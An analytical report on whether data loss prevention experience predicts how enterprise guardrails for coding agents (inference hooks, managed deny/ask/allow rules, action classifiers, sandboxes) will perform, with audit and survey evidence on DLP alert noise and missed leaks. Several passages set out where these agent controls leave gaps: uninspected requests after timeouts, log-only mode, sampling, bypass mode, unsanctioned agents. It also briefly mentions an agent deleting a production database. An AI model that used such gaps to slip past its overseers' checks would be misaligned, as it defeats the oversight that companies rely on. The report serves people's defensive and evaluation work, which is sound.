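# What data loss prevention deployments predict about enterprise guardrails for coding agents

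## What are data loss prevention and coding-agent guardrails?

Data loss prevention (DLP) is software that looks for sensitive data wherever a company stores, uses or sends it, and logs, warns about or blocks what it finds. Companies have run it for about two decades, mostly on email, laptops and file stores, to keep customer records, payment details and trade secrets from leaving the company. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by reading files, running commands and calling other tools. It often works with a developer's own credentials, so it can reach much of the data DLP is meant to protect. Companies have started to put controls, usually called guardrails, on what coding agents may see or do.

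Coding-agent guardrails have a very short record compared with DLP. Whether DLP's long record helps predict how they will perform depends on how similar the controls are, and some have very little in common.

### How DLP finds sensitive data

Practitioners sort data by what is happening to it. Data at rest is stored in a database, a cloud drive or a laptop's disk. Data in motion is crossing a network, as an email or an upload. Data in use is data that someone is editing, copying or deleting. *What is data loss prevention (DLP)?*, an explainer by Holdsworth and Kosinski for IBM, which sells data security software, sorts DLP products by where they run: network DLP watches traffic, endpoint DLP runs on the device and can stop a user there, and cloud DLP scans online storage.

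To recognise sensitive data, the software mostly relies on fairly crude tests. Pattern matching looks for a format. Holdsworth and Kosinski give the example of an American Express card number, which has 15 digits and starts with 3. Other numbers fit that format too, so the software can also check for the company's name or an expiry date nearby. Keyword matching looks for words that suggest sensitive data, such as "salary" or the code name of a project. Fingerprinting computes a hash, a short string derived from a file's contents, and compares it with the hashes of files the company wants to protect. A plain hash matches only an identical copy, so it rarely raises a false alarm but easily misses an edited draft. Some DLP relies on labels, which are tags such as "confidential" that a person or another program has already attached to a file, and its accuracy depends on those labels being accurate.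 (Holdsworth and Kosinski use "fingerprinting" to mean labels, but most people in the trade mean hashes.) Newer products add machine-learning models that estimate whether a passage looks sensitive. All of these methods are forms of content inspection, which means checking the data in a message, file or prompt against patterns or a model of what is sensitive.

When something matches, the software can log the event, warn the user, block the transfer, encrypt the data or ask the user to authenticate again. The first three responses matter most in this report.

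Suppose a payroll clerk emails an outside accountant a message containing a nine-digit number. US Social Security numbers, US bank routing numbers and many invoice numbers all have nine digits.

When the clerk presses "send," the data is in motion, and the mail gateway hands the message to the DLP software. The software extracts the text of the body and attachments, and a pattern rule finds nine digits in a row. The rule can discard a few candidates, since the US government never issues a Social Security number beginning with 000. But Social Security numbers have no check digit, a digit calculated from the others that lets software reject most random strings that look like payment card numbers. Most nine-digit strings therefore match the rule, and the software has to rely on context. It checks whether "SSN" or "date of birth" appears within a few words, whether the number is on any list the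 company has loaded of its employees' real numbers, and whether the attachment carries a label. The company's policy may also consider the recipient and the quantity, so that one number produces a log entry, a handful produce a warning that the clerk can click through, and a spreadsheet of 500 is blocked.

Suppose the software blocks the message, but the number was an invoice reference. The clerk's email is held up, and an analyst has to investigate the alert to confirm that nothing happened. Or suppose the number was a Social Security number, but the clerk wrote only "here's the one you wanted". With no keyword or label near the number, the software lets the message through and nobody finds out. If the company loosens the rule to avoid blocking invoices, it will miss more messages like the second one.

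### What a coding agent does, and what can stop it

Developers tend to give an agent a task rather than a question. According to GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises*, a session on the code-hosting service begins when someone assigns the agent to an issue (a written bug report or request) or prompts it to create or edit a pull request (a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main code). Other agents run on the developer's machine, in a terminal or an editor. In both cases, the model acts only through the surrounding software, by sending requests to read a file, run a test or fetch a page. Each request is a tool call, and one task can easily take dozens.

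A coding agent that has fixed a login bug might ask to run `git push`, a tool call that copies the new code from the developer's laptop to a shared server. Of an agent's actions, this is about the closest to sending an email. The controls below come from the documentation of GitHub and of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. No single product applies them all in this order.

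Before a coding agent pushes code, content inspection software can scan the developer's request, the files the agent has read, and the proposed command. For a push, the command is the least useful of these because it includes the destination but not the code being sent. Administrators can also act earlier by preventing the agent from seeing specified files. *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) describes GitHub's extension of this control to the desktop app and command-line versions of Copilot, its AI coding product.

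GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, the reference for Copilot administrators, describes deny, ask and allow rules, where deny overrides ask and ask overrides allow. Its sample configuration allows the agent to run a project's tests, denies it access to the folder that holds a user's SSH keys (login credentials for other machines), and requires approval for `git push`. Once a company has written any such rules, a command that matches none of them also needs approval by default.

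So the push produces an approval prompt (not to be confused with the text a user sends to a model), which is a request for the developer to read the agent's next command and allow or refuse it. Where the company has not set an ask rule, the developer can often save the answer as an allow rule and not be prompted again. Under a company ask rule, the same prompt appears at the next push even if the developer approved the last one.

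If the company had written no rules, a model called an action classifier might have decided in the developer's place whether the agent's proposed action could run. GitHub (2026) made one generally available on 26 October as "assisted permissions". A large language model evaluates each request, allows those it classifies as clearly safe, and refers the rest to the developer. Claude Code also has an action classifier.

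Even if the developer approves the push, an access limit can still block it. An access limit is a restriction that makes an action impossible, such as a sandbox, a closed network route or a narrow credential. For instance, an administrator can stop Copilot from supplying a GitHub login token to commands inside its sandbox, which leaves the push with no token to authenticate with. An access limit doesn't classify anything, so it can't misjudge a particular command, but it can be set in the wrong place and block legitimate work. GitHub warns that blocking access to the folders where development tools keep their settings and caches may break builds.

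Several of these guardrails have an obvious relative in DLP.

| Guardrail | Nearest DLP counterpart | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Content inspection of prompts and tool results | Scanning of outgoing email and uploads | Close; it can be the same software |
| Content exclusion | Labels that put a file off limits | Close |
| Managed settings | Central policy that staff cannot switch off | Close |
| Deny rule | Blocked actions on a laptop, such as copying to an outside device | Partial: the rule matches the action, whatever the data |
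| Allow rule | Exception for a team, sender or destination | Partial |
| Approval prompt | Warning that the user can click through | Partial: DLP warns people about their own act, and only on suspicion |
| Action classifier | None | DLP models look at data and odd traffic, not at whether a command may run |
| Access limit | None | Companies use identity and access management for this, alongside DLP |

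The last row is arguable, because Holdsworth and Kosinski include "least-privilege" access, which gives each user only the access the job needs, among the things DLP tools can enforce. But limiting access is a different mechanism from reading the contents of an email, so a study of false alarms in email scanning provides no evidence about it.

### Where the two already meet

For content inspection, a company's existing DLP system can now serve as a coding agent's guardrail. On 5 August 2026 Anthropic launched inference hooks, which connect Claude to that system. Anthropic's announcement, *Inference hooks* (2026), lists Netskope, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Zscaler among the security vendors whose servers customers can connect.

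When a user submits a prompt, Anthropic sends the transcript to a server run by the customer or its vendor and waits for the server to allow or deny the request. A denied request never reaches the model. The server also checks tool results, such as the contents of a file the agent has just opened, before the model receives them. It checks tool calls only if an administrator has turned on a separate setting, and then one decision covers every call in the model's response. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* documentation lists DLP as the most common use.

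Palo Alto Networks tells customers that their existing policies, including their own definitions of "confidential", now apply to Claude without being rewritten. If this sales claim is accurate, policies that already cause false alarms will cause them with Claude too. A rule that misfires on invoice numbers in email will have more nine-digit numbers to misfire on in source code and test data.

A false alarm may also disrupt more work here than it does in email, because a developer could lose an afternoon's session where the payroll clerk lost one email. The server can only allow or deny a request, so it cannot black out the offending number and let the rest through. Because each request carries the whole conversation, a server that scans all of it will keep denying every later message until the user removes the content. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, this means rewinding the session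 to the prompt that first brought the content in.

Administrators can loosen these controls by inspecting only a percentage of requests, exempting people in chosen roles, or using log-only mode (Anthropic calls it "shadow mode"), in which the server returns verdicts but nothing is blocked. If the company's server doesn't answer within five seconds, the request goes through uninspected by default, according to Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks*. The hooks also don't cover companies that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. A company with inference hooks switched on may therefore check every request or very few.

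Inference hooks appear to have left beta. Digital Matters' *Claude Enterprise Security Controls* (2026) lists them as generally available to Claude Enterprise customers from 5 November. Anthropic's *Release notes* for that day are vaguer, listing the hooks in a group of new controls with "several in beta". By late November, however, the main documentation page no longer had a beta notice.

GitHub adopted a different DLP practice, a central policy that staff cannot switch off. An administrator maintains GitHub's managed settings in a configuration file for the whole enterprise. Copilot users can ordinarily choose a bypass mode, or "yolo mode", in which the agent runs commands, opens files and fetches web pages without asking. In June 2026 GitHub let enterprises forbid this mode, and GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* described this option as the file's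 "first governance capability". The file became generally available on 1 July with five settings, which override the user's own and refresh every hour, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026). By late November it had 20, including the deny, ask and allow rules, lists of approved tool servers, and a sandbox that an enterprise can make compulsory.

The ban on bypass mode leaves assisted permissions available, so a model may still approve commands unless the enterprise turns those off too. The ban applies only to clients where a developer is present, as GitHub noted when it extended managed settings to its cloud agent. Other companies' agents that run on GitHub, such as Claude and OpenAI's Codex, have separate policies, so restricting Copilot's cloud agent does not restrict them. None of these controls cover an agent that a developer has installed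 without telling anyone.

Anthropic advises large organisations to set up central settings for Claude Code first, then permissions, sandboxing and eventually monitoring.

### Error rates and base rates

People arguing about whether any of these controls work tend to get a few ratios wrong. Here are invented counts for a control that checks 100,000 events (emails or tool calls).

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
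|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful, here 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful events that the control lets through, 10 of 100, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags or blocks, 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged or blocked events that are harmful, 90 of 1,089, or about 8%.

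So a control that correctly classifies 99% of harmless events and 90% of harmful ones still produces a queue in which eleven out of twelve alerts are false. Security staff often call this 92% the "false positive rate", but it is one minus the precision. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert, which here is 1%.

Write $b$ for the base rate, $m$ for the false negative rate and $f$ for the false positive rate. Then

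$$\text{precision} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

With the same control, precision rises from 8% to 48% if harmful events become ten times as common, and falls below 1% if they become ten times rarer. Precision measured on email is therefore not a reliable estimate for a coding agent, even when the same server applies the same rules. The false positive rate may also differ, since harmless code looks different from harmless office mail.

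The easiest number for administrators to get is the block rate, which isn't one of these four. The settings page for inference hooks shows it during a partial rollout, as denials divided by all verdicts. In the table it would be about 1.1%, even if all 1,089 denials were mistakes. To find out how well the control works, somebody has to review the flagged events to see which were harmful, and then estimate what the control missed.

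### What the DLP record can be evidence for

The record of data loss prevention is most relevant to inspecting prompts and tool results, where coding-agent guardrails use the same rules and sometimes the same server. If pattern rules have given analysts too many false alerts for years, anyone who expects the same rules to work better on source code should have to show why. The record is also decent evidence of how staff react when a control interrupts ordinary work, how reviewers handle more alerts than they can read, and how readily companies grant exceptions. Developers do different work from payroll clerks, but they also have deadlines, so they may react to interruptions in similar ways.

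Data loss prevention (DLP) deployments are poor evidence about action classifiers and access limits because DLP has no counterpart to either. They also can't show how often agents take harmful actions, which requires observing agents. Nor do they cover harms that involve no leak, such as an agent deleting a production database, because DLP was never designed to detect them.

Even for DLP itself, the logs provide a good deal of evidence about false positives but much less about false negatives, because they contain only what the software flagged. For example, a log would not include a Social Security number that the software missed because no keyword appeared beside it.

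## How many DLP alerts are false, and what does that do to review?

Companies rarely publish their DLP logs, so most figures on false alerts come from surveys. One exception comes from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits. After the FDIC discovered in 2015 and early 2016 that several departing employees had taken large amounts of sensitive data, its inspector general published how many alerts the agency's DLP tool had raised and how many people were reading them.

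### 604,178 alerts and one reviewer

The FDIC Office of Inspector General reported in *The FDIC's Process for Identifying and Reporting Major Information Security Incidents* (2016) that the agency's DLP tool flagged 604,178 events in the six months through February 2016. Of these, 389,338 were copies to removable media such as USB drives, 105,678 were emails or web uploads, and 109,162 involved files on the internal network that too many people could open. Each event required a manual review. One person handled the removable-media events and could not get to most of them. The security staff therefore looked only at USB copying by people who had recently left, because they considered them more likely to take data.

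The period had about 122 working days, or roughly 3,200 removable-media events a day. At one minute each, a day's events would take 53 hours to read, and the reviewer could have read only 480 of them, or 15%, in an eight-hour shift. A minute is probably too little, because the reviewer often has to find out what the person was working on. Thiemann, Marsh and Lundell (2025), in *Organizations Struggle to Manage Data Loss Prevention (DLP) Alert Noise*, describe security teams that lack either the time to go through their alerts or the context to settle them quickly.

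FDIC staff escalated 91 events to the agency's incident response team: 59 from email and web traffic, 29 from laptops and removable media, and three from shared files.

Dividing the 91 escalations by the 604,178 alerts gives 0.015%, but this doesn't measure precision, the share of flagged events that are harmful, because nobody had examined most of the events. Some of the 91 may also have been harmless, since escalation meant only that an event deserved investigation. The units may not match either. The tool logged an event each time somebody copied flagged data, so one employee copying a thousand documents could produce many events but a single escalation.

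A random sample would have given the FDIC a usable estimate of precision. Reading 400 randomly chosen events at the same pace would have taken less than seven hours. If none were harmful, the FDIC could have been 95% confident that precision was below about 0.75%.

The backlog delayed the discovery of real incidents. On 16 and 17 September and 15 October 2015, a specialist in the FDIC's office in Gainesville, Florida, copied more than 1,200 documents, including bank customers' Social Security numbers, to a personal USB drive. The employee's last day was 15 October. The DLP reviewer reported the copying on 23 October, five weeks after it began. *The FDIC's Response, Reporting, and Interactions with Congress Concerning Information Security Incidents* (2018), by the FDIC Office of Inspector General, covers this case and seven others. The tool had detected all eight, but staff found the downloads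 4 to 68 days later, always after the employee had left.

All eight cases involved departing employees, but that may only be because the FDIC focused its review on them. If a current employee had copied the same files to a USB drive, the tool could have flagged it, but nobody would have read the alert. The FDIC did not consistently review even departing workers. In *Controls over Separating Personnel's Access to Sensitive Information* (2017), the FDIC Office of Inspector General found that at least 252 of the 587 contractors (43%) who left in the year to September 2016 never had the priority DLP review that the agency used for departing staff.

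The 2016 audit gives several reasons for the volume of alerts. The FDIC had extended the tool to removable media only in September 2015, and its chief information officer told the auditors that nobody had planned properly for the extra work. Copying files to USB drives was routine at the agency, with few restrictions until March 2016. The agency also had no common standards for classifying data, so the people choosing keywords and patterns had no agreed list of what needed the most protection.

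Without such a list, rules tend to be broad. The FDIC Office of Inspector General gives the example of a rule that flags any document containing "SIFI" (systemically important financial institution) when someone emails it outside the agency. That rule would flag both a confidential plan for winding up a failing bank and a public speech about bank regulation.

Some of this has since changed. The FDIC stopped most staff from copying to removable media in March 2016, which substantially reduced flagged events, and by April 2018 the inspector general had closed its recommendation that the agency review how it used the tool. *The FDIC's Incident Detection and Response Program* (2026), an audit by the FDIC Office of Inspector General, looked at the agency's DLP processes again and reported no weakness in the control area that includes them. But the audit gives no alert counts or reviewer numbers,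 so it doesn't show whether reviewers now keep up. The audit also tested logs from a different security tool, and 45 of 50 simulated attacks produced no alert in the FDIC's central logging system.

### Why a fairly accurate rule still raises mostly false alerts

The FDIC's rules may have been crude, but a much better rule can also bury its reviewers if harmful events are rare enough.

Suppose software checks $N$ events. As before, $b$ is the base rate, $m$ the false negative rate and $f$ the false positive rate. There are $bN$ harmful events, and the software flags $bN(1-m)$ of them. There are $(1-b)N$ harmless events, and it flags $(1-b)Nf$ of those. Dividing one by the other, $N$ cancels:

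$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-m}{f}$$

This is the earlier precision formula rewritten as odds. The fraction $b/(1-b)$ is the odds that an event is harmful before the software checks it. The fraction $(1-m)/f$ is how many times more likely the software is to flag a harmful event than a harmless one.

Suppose a company's staff send 200,000 emails a day to outside recipients, and 20 of them contain personal data that should not leave. The company's DLP rule catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It therefore flags 16 leaks and about 1,000 harmless emails a day, for a precision of 1.6%. Precision is this low, even though the rule is 160 times as likely to flag a leak as a harmless email, because harmless emails outnumber leaks 9,999 to 1.

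Even if the rule caught all 20 leaks, precision would rise only to 2%. For half the alerts to be real, the company would have to cut its false positive rate from one harmless email in 200 to about one in 12,500.

It could also look where leaks are more common. If one group's emails were 20 times as likely to be leaks, the same rule would have a precision of about 24% on that group. The FDIC did something like this when it concentrated on departing employees, which was sensible with one reviewer, but it meant that nobody read the alerts about everybody else's USB drives.

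The result also depends on what counts as harmful. Suppose the payroll clerk from the earlier example emails a real Social Security number to the accountant who runs the company's payroll, and the software raises an alert. The software has identified the data correctly, but the alert is still false because the company allows the email. The FDIC's auditors used "false positive" this way, giving the example of copying files to removable media for legitimate business. Better pattern matching would prevent an alert about an invoice number, but preventing the alert about the accountant's email requires information about who may send what to whom.

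### What security leaders report

Security leaders put the share of false alerts well below the 98% in that invented example. Cyberhaven surveyed 300 of them for *The DLP Disconnect*. They reported that 51% of alerts were false on average, and 65% said benign alerts overwhelmed their team. Cyberhaven sells a competitor to the "legacy DLP" it asked about, and its report doesn't explain how it found the respondents or worded the questions.

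Enterprise Strategy Group, a market research firm, has produced lower estimates. MIND's *Alerts and false positives* reports 47%, from the firm's survey of 100 senior security and IT leaders. MIND, another DLP vendor, sponsored the survey, and its press release described the 47% as "a majority". TechTarget's *DLP and DSPM* cites research by the same firm that found an average of 38%, and 82% of its respondents said responding to alerts was a significant burden or forced them to trade off other priorities.

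The firm's larger survey, Enterprise Strategy Group's *Reinventing Data Loss Prevention* (2025), is better evidence about workload than about error rates. Of the 370 IT and cybersecurity professionals surveyed in the US and Canada, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, 72% found their DLP software and policies challenging or very challenging to administer, and 92% considered reducing alert noise important. The published summaries name no sponsor, though TechTarget's *DLP in the GenAI Era* discloses that the firm's analysts have business relationships with technology vendors.

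That article also reports that respondents' companies had six DLP tools on average, so staff may have to write the same exception several times, and one email can presumably trigger more than one alert. Respondents estimated that their companies had discovered 56% of their sensitive data and classified 40% of what they had discovered. Together, those averages would mean that the companies had classified about a fifth of their sensitive data, so the FDIC's trouble with classification seems fairly typical.

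The 38%, 47% and 51% figures are all weak measurements of how often DLP is wrong. Managers reported them, and a manager can know the outcome only of alerts that somebody reviewed. The FDIC's reviewer, for example, could have reported only on USB copying by departing employees. Vendors that sell a replacement also gain from a high figure.

Averaging companies' false-alert rates can also misstate the share of all alerts that are false. Suppose one company has 1,000 alerts, 30% of them false, and another has 99,000, 72% of them false. The average of the two rates is 51%, but about 72% of all their alerts are false. A survey that weights companies equally gives too little weight to those whose reviewers have the most alerts to read.

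Respondents may also disagree about what "false" means. In the company with 200,000 emails, for half the alerts to be real, the rule would have to misfire on only one harmless email in 12,500, which is unlikely for a rule that looks for nine-digit numbers. Real companies may have more leaks or narrower rules, but some respondents probably also count any correctly identified Social Security number as a true alert, including the one the clerk was allowed to send. The surveys are decent evidence that security leaders find false alerts common and tiring, but they don't establish much else.

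### What tuning gains and costs

Companies respond to false alerts by tuning their rules to flag less. An administrator can raise the confidence threshold for a model's alerts, or require an email to contain ten Social Security numbers rather than one, in which case the rule ignores smaller leaks.

Exclusions make the software skip certain senders, destinations or types of file. Among Cyberhaven's respondents, 44% said they had disabled inspection of archive files such as zips, and 42% of large files. Some had switched DLP off for whole departments (39% for marketing, 34% for human resources and 32% for finance). Human resources and finance hold a company's payroll data, so excluding them probably removes many true alerts as well as many false ones.

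A format check for Social Security numbers accepts about 89% of all nine-digit strings. Exact matching instead compares what the software finds with a list of the company's real data. If that list has 10,000 real numbers, a random nine-digit string will match one of them once in 100,000 tries. But the software will miss a new employee's number until it's added to the list, and exact matching can't help with information that has no fixed form. TechTarget gives the example of a confidential paragraph about a planned merger, which might not trigger any rule.

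Here are three invented settings for the company with 200,000 emails and 20 leaks a day. The last column assumes that the software only logs alerts and that one reviewer reads up to 480 of them a day, picked at random.

| Rule | Leaks flagged | False alerts | Precision | Leaks the reviewer finds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One number near a keyword | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% | 7 or 8 |
| Ten or more numbers near a keyword | 6 | 60 | 9% | 6 |
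| Exact match with the company's list | 11 | 5 | 69% | 11 |

Exact matching flags five fewer leaks than the original rule, but the reviewer finds more leaks because the whole queue takes only 16 minutes to read. When review is the bottleneck, a rule that misses more leaks can still be better. The higher threshold also improves precision, nearly sixfold, so an administrator who looked only at precision would approve both changes, even though the reviewer finds fewer leaks with the higher threshold than with the original rule.

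The administrator would have trouble noticing the difference, because missed leaks produce no alerts. Finding them takes something like a seeded test, in which somebody sends a harmless imitation of a leak to see whether the software catches it. Without such tests, complaints about false alerts will tend to make the rules looser.

If the software blocked emails instead of logging them, the original rule would stop 16 leaks a day without waiting for a reviewer, but it would also stop 1,000 emails that people needed to send. Few companies would put up with that for long. In a 2026 survey, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that false positives and business pressure limit how far companies enforce DLP.

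Newer products may do better. TechTarget credits recent tools from several large vendors with "driving down alert noise", but gives no measurements. Source code seems hard for any of them to handle. Thiemann and Marsh, who wrote Enterprise Strategy Group's report on the 370 professionals, warn that pattern rules can be brittle and need considerable maintenance, and that software code can be difficult to categorise. Passwords and access keys often have a recognisable format, and developers already have experience with scanners that look for them, but most of a company's private code has no such format. Plain hashes won't help much, since coding agents often edit files and any edit changes the hash.

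## How much data loss does DLP prevent?

A company might reasonably put up with hundreds of false alerts a day if DLP stopped most of its real leaks, but it is hard to find out whether it does. That would require comparing losses at similar companies with and without the software, and counting the leaks the software missed as well as the ones it logged. The existing evidence suggests that DLP stops many accidental leaks, at least where they match a rule and pass through a channel the company watches. It does much worse against people who take data on purpose. The evidence doesn't support a specific percentage for the share of all leaks that DLP prevents.

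Some of the evidence is much stronger than the rest. A controlled trial can show that a security measure changed what people did, although the clearest example tested warnings about snooping, not DLP. Tests with made-up data can show which data DLP software blocks when somebody tries to send it. Incident counts mostly show that the software is running, and surveys show what managers believe about their own systems. Vendor-commissioned estimates are weaker still, because they are those beliefs expressed as a percentage.

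### A trial of warnings at a hospital

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the hospital's monitoring system flagged 444 employees for opening, without permission, the record of a patient whose care they had no part in. The hospital emailed about half of them the night they were flagged, telling them that it had identified the access, knew of no work reason for it, and considered unauthorised access a privacy violation. It sent the other half nothing, and disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

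| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |

The warning cut the share of repeat offenders by about 95%. The paper's title calls the trial nonrandomised, but its text says the hospital chose the 219 at random, so the two groups may have differed. Any such difference would have to be very unusual to explain the gap between 2% and 40%. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software that monitors access to patient records.

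This trial recorded no data leaving the hospital. Of the 326 repeat violations, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first violation, so most of these employees were probably checking on a relative or a colleague. An email showing that access is monitored may be enough to stop that. An employee who takes customer files to a new job has more to gain and is already leaving, so the threat of discipline matters less.

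The hospital also later verified that every flagged access was a violation, whereas DLP warnings are often wrong. An employee who has received ten false warnings about invoice numbers may not read the eleventh. The trial measured its results with the same monitoring system that triggered the warnings, so if a warned employee had found a way to look that the system didn't detect, the trial would have counted that as a success.

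The speed of the warnings probably helped too. In the group that received no warning, 88 of the repeat violations came within ten days of the first. A hospital that found violations as slowly as the FDIC found its downloads would have sent some warnings after the second violation.

Still, this is decent evidence that a prompt and accurate warning can change what people do, even when the software blocks nothing. A company running DLP in log-only mode could try the same thing, provided it could tell by the end of the day which alerts were real.

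### What the US tax agency's software blocked

Tests with made-up data do test DLP, but they are further from measuring how much it reduces losses. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has published two sets of these tests.

TIGTA's *The First Phase of the Data Loss Prevention Solution Is Working* (2019) tested the IRS's software on ordinary email. The auditors wrote 30 emails containing fake personal data to test 12 of the IRS's common rules, with variations such as putting the number in an attachment instead of the body. An IRS employee tried to send them to an outside address while the auditors recorded which ones the software blocked. For any that got through, the auditors investigated whether the rule needed changing or there was an acceptable reason. They concluded that the software "generally identified and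 blocked" common types of personal data, as its designers intended.

TIGTA doesn't say how many of the 30 emails got through at first, so the audit provides no false negative rate. Even if the software had blocked all 30, we could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about one in ten emails like these. Because the auditors wrote the emails to match the rules, the test shows that the software follows its rules but not whether those rules cover what IRS employees actually leak. The agency's first rules looked for a number in the Social Security format together with a keyword such as "SSN," so they might well have missed the payroll clerk's "here's the one you wanted."

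Blocking an email also doesn't always prevent a loss. IRS policy forbids employees to email personal data outside the agency without an approved exception. When an employee breaks this rule by sending data to another government office or a taxpayer's representative for work, the alert goes to a liaison in their business unit. These liaisons are the main recipients of DLP alerts, which suggests that many of the blocked emails were ordinary work emails that broke the rule. Blocking them has some value, since an outsider could intercept an unencrypted email. But the intended recipients were probably entitled to the data and presumably received it another way.

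TIGTA's *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve the Data Loss Prevention Solution* (2024) describes a harder test, in which the auditors posed as an insider stealing data and tried several ways of moving mock taxpayer records out of the IRS network. The software blocked some attempts and let others through, and in at least one case the auditors could read the data on a personal device afterwards. The public version redacts the methods and most of the results, so it gives no success rate either. TIGTA recommended stricter rules to prevent deliberate theft, and the IRS agreed to review its rules and add more by November 2025.

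By then a contractor had already stolen tax return information on thousands of the wealthiest people in the US from the IRS, and had given it to a news organisation in November 2020. The agency's DLP system was probably incomplete at the time. In 2019 only one of its three planned components was working, and the IRS didn't expect the other two until June 2021. So the theft doesn't show that a complete system would have failed, although the auditors got data past a system that the IRS described as complete.

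Independent tests of three commercial products similarly found that they could stop ordinary accidental file uploads but not someone determined to get data out.

This is roughly what one would expect from content inspection. The software looks for data in the form its rules describe, and a thief, unlike a careless employee, has a reason to change that form.

TIGTA notes that deliberate insiders may account for a smaller share of incidents. They could still cause most of the harm. Suppose a company has 95 accidental leaks a year, each exposing ten people, and five thefts, each exposing 10,000. If its DLP stops 80% of the accidents and 20% of the thefts, it prevents 77 of the 100 leaks but protects only about 21% of the people whose data would otherwise have leaked. A vendor could accurately report either figure as the share of data loss prevented.

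### Two components still missing after eight years

DLP software, however good, prevents no data loss on channels where it isn't turned on. The IRS started its DLP project in 2010 and planned to finish by the end of 2014.

| Component | Planned release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Data in motion (email, file transfers, web traffic) | December 2012 | Went live in May 2015 |
| Data at rest (stored files) | August 2013 | Still missing in August 2019 |
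| Data in use (printing, copying to USB drives) | December 2014 | Still missing in August 2019 |

According to the IRS, the main cause was that maintaining and expanding the email and web component after release took more effort than expected. Part of that effort went into false positives. For example, a US postal code with its four-digit extension has nine digits, as a Social Security number does. Staff also had to write exclusions for particular websites that kept setting off the rules. The auditors found very little progress on the other two components from May 2015 to November 2017. So besides taking up reviewers' time, false alerts keep the people who tune one channel from extending protection to the next.

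Project management and union negotiations also caused delays. The team had not updated its project management plan since August 2011. The IRS had to negotiate with the employees' union before using the software on staff. This took about a year for the email and web component, and the IRS had to negotiate again for the others. Meanwhile it paid about $1.2 million over four fiscal years for licences to the two components it wasn't using. The IRS disputed that this was wasteful, because the Treasury had bought the whole package at a very large discount.

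A private company without a union agreement to negotiate might move faster. But partial coverage limits what DLP can prevent at any organization. If 40% of a company's accidental leaks go by email, and a rule blocks 80% of those, an auditor who tested only that rule would report 80%. But if the company watches only email, it prevents at most 32% of its accidental leaks, and fewer if some senders get the data out another way after the block.

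### What incident counts show

By the time of the 2024 audit, the IRS said that all three components were running, and it gave the auditors its incident counts.

| Component | Incidents in 2022 | Incidents in 2023 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data in motion | 88,254 | 95,491 | +8% |
| Data in use | 139,678 | 158,077 | +13% |
| Data at rest | 122,211 | 191,166 | +56% |

Adding these three counts together would produce a number with no clear meaning, because they measure different things. The data-in-motion component blocks transmissions, while the data-in-use component detects risky actions and warns users about some of them. A data-at-rest incident means that a scan found sensitive data stored without protection, whether or not anyone was trying to send it anywhere.

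The increases are hard to interpret too. A 56% rise in unprotected stored data could mean that employees became more careless, that the scans reached more drives, or that somebody broadened a rule. In two weeks of May 2018, when only the email and web component existed, the software generated 1,561 incidents, or about 41,000 a year at that rate. The 2022 count for that component was more than twice as high, but the IRS had added at least one rule in between, for payment card numbers. The count should fall if DLP is teaching employees to be careful, but rise if the software is getting better at finding leaks.

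The IRS used these metrics to measure how well the components worked. TIGTA reviewed them and "determined that a DLP tool was in place", which is about all the counts can show.

A more useful number would be how many blocked messages contained real personal data and were going to someone who shouldn't have it. The IRS may be able to produce one, since its staff analyse each potential incident to decide whether a disclosure occurred or was attempted. Neither audit reports how many incidents turned out to be real disclosures. In the 2019 audit, TIGTA checked 56 of the 1,561 incidents and found that staff had reviewed and resolved all 56 correctly. The auditors picked the 56 by judgment, and 30 of them were high-severity, so the result may not hold for the rest. But at about 110 incidents a day, there were few enough for staff to read.

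### What companies say about their worst incident

Surveys cover many more organisations than the two federal agencies whose auditors published details. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 433 IT and security professionals for *DLP in the AI Era* (2026). Among respondents who had experienced data loss, only 16% said DLP blocked their most significant incident before the data left.

The 16% figure doesn't measure the share of data loss that DLP prevents, because the question went to people who had lost data and was about their most significant incident. Both conditions tend to select DLP's failures. Suppose every company faces ten attempted leaks a year and its DLP stops eight. If respondents judge an incident by the damage it did, the most significant one will always be one of the two that got out, and the figure will be 0%. If they judge it by the damage it could have done, and DLP is equally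 good at stopping large and small leaks, the same software will produce a figure of 80%. A company whose DLP stopped every leak might also say that it had no data loss, and so be left out of the calculation.

Respondents also can't report leaks that nobody discovered, which biases the results in the other direction. They chose generative AI tools most often as a risk for data leaving the company, but only 29% could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data sent to those tools. In a survey by Netskope (2026), a security vendor, 88% of respondents could not distinguish personal AI accounts from the company's own. Many of these companies would struggle to say how much data they lose through AI tools, let alone how much loss DLP prevents.

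The survey's sponsor, Jazz, also has an interest in a low number, because it sells a newer kind of DLP and tells readers that the rule-based kind "is broken". Thales, which financed the survey described in Cloud Security Alliance's *Unstructured data surges as enterprises struggle to maintain visibility and security*, helped write the questionnaire, though the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the results. If Jazz had a similar role, it may have influenced the decision to ask about the worst incident.

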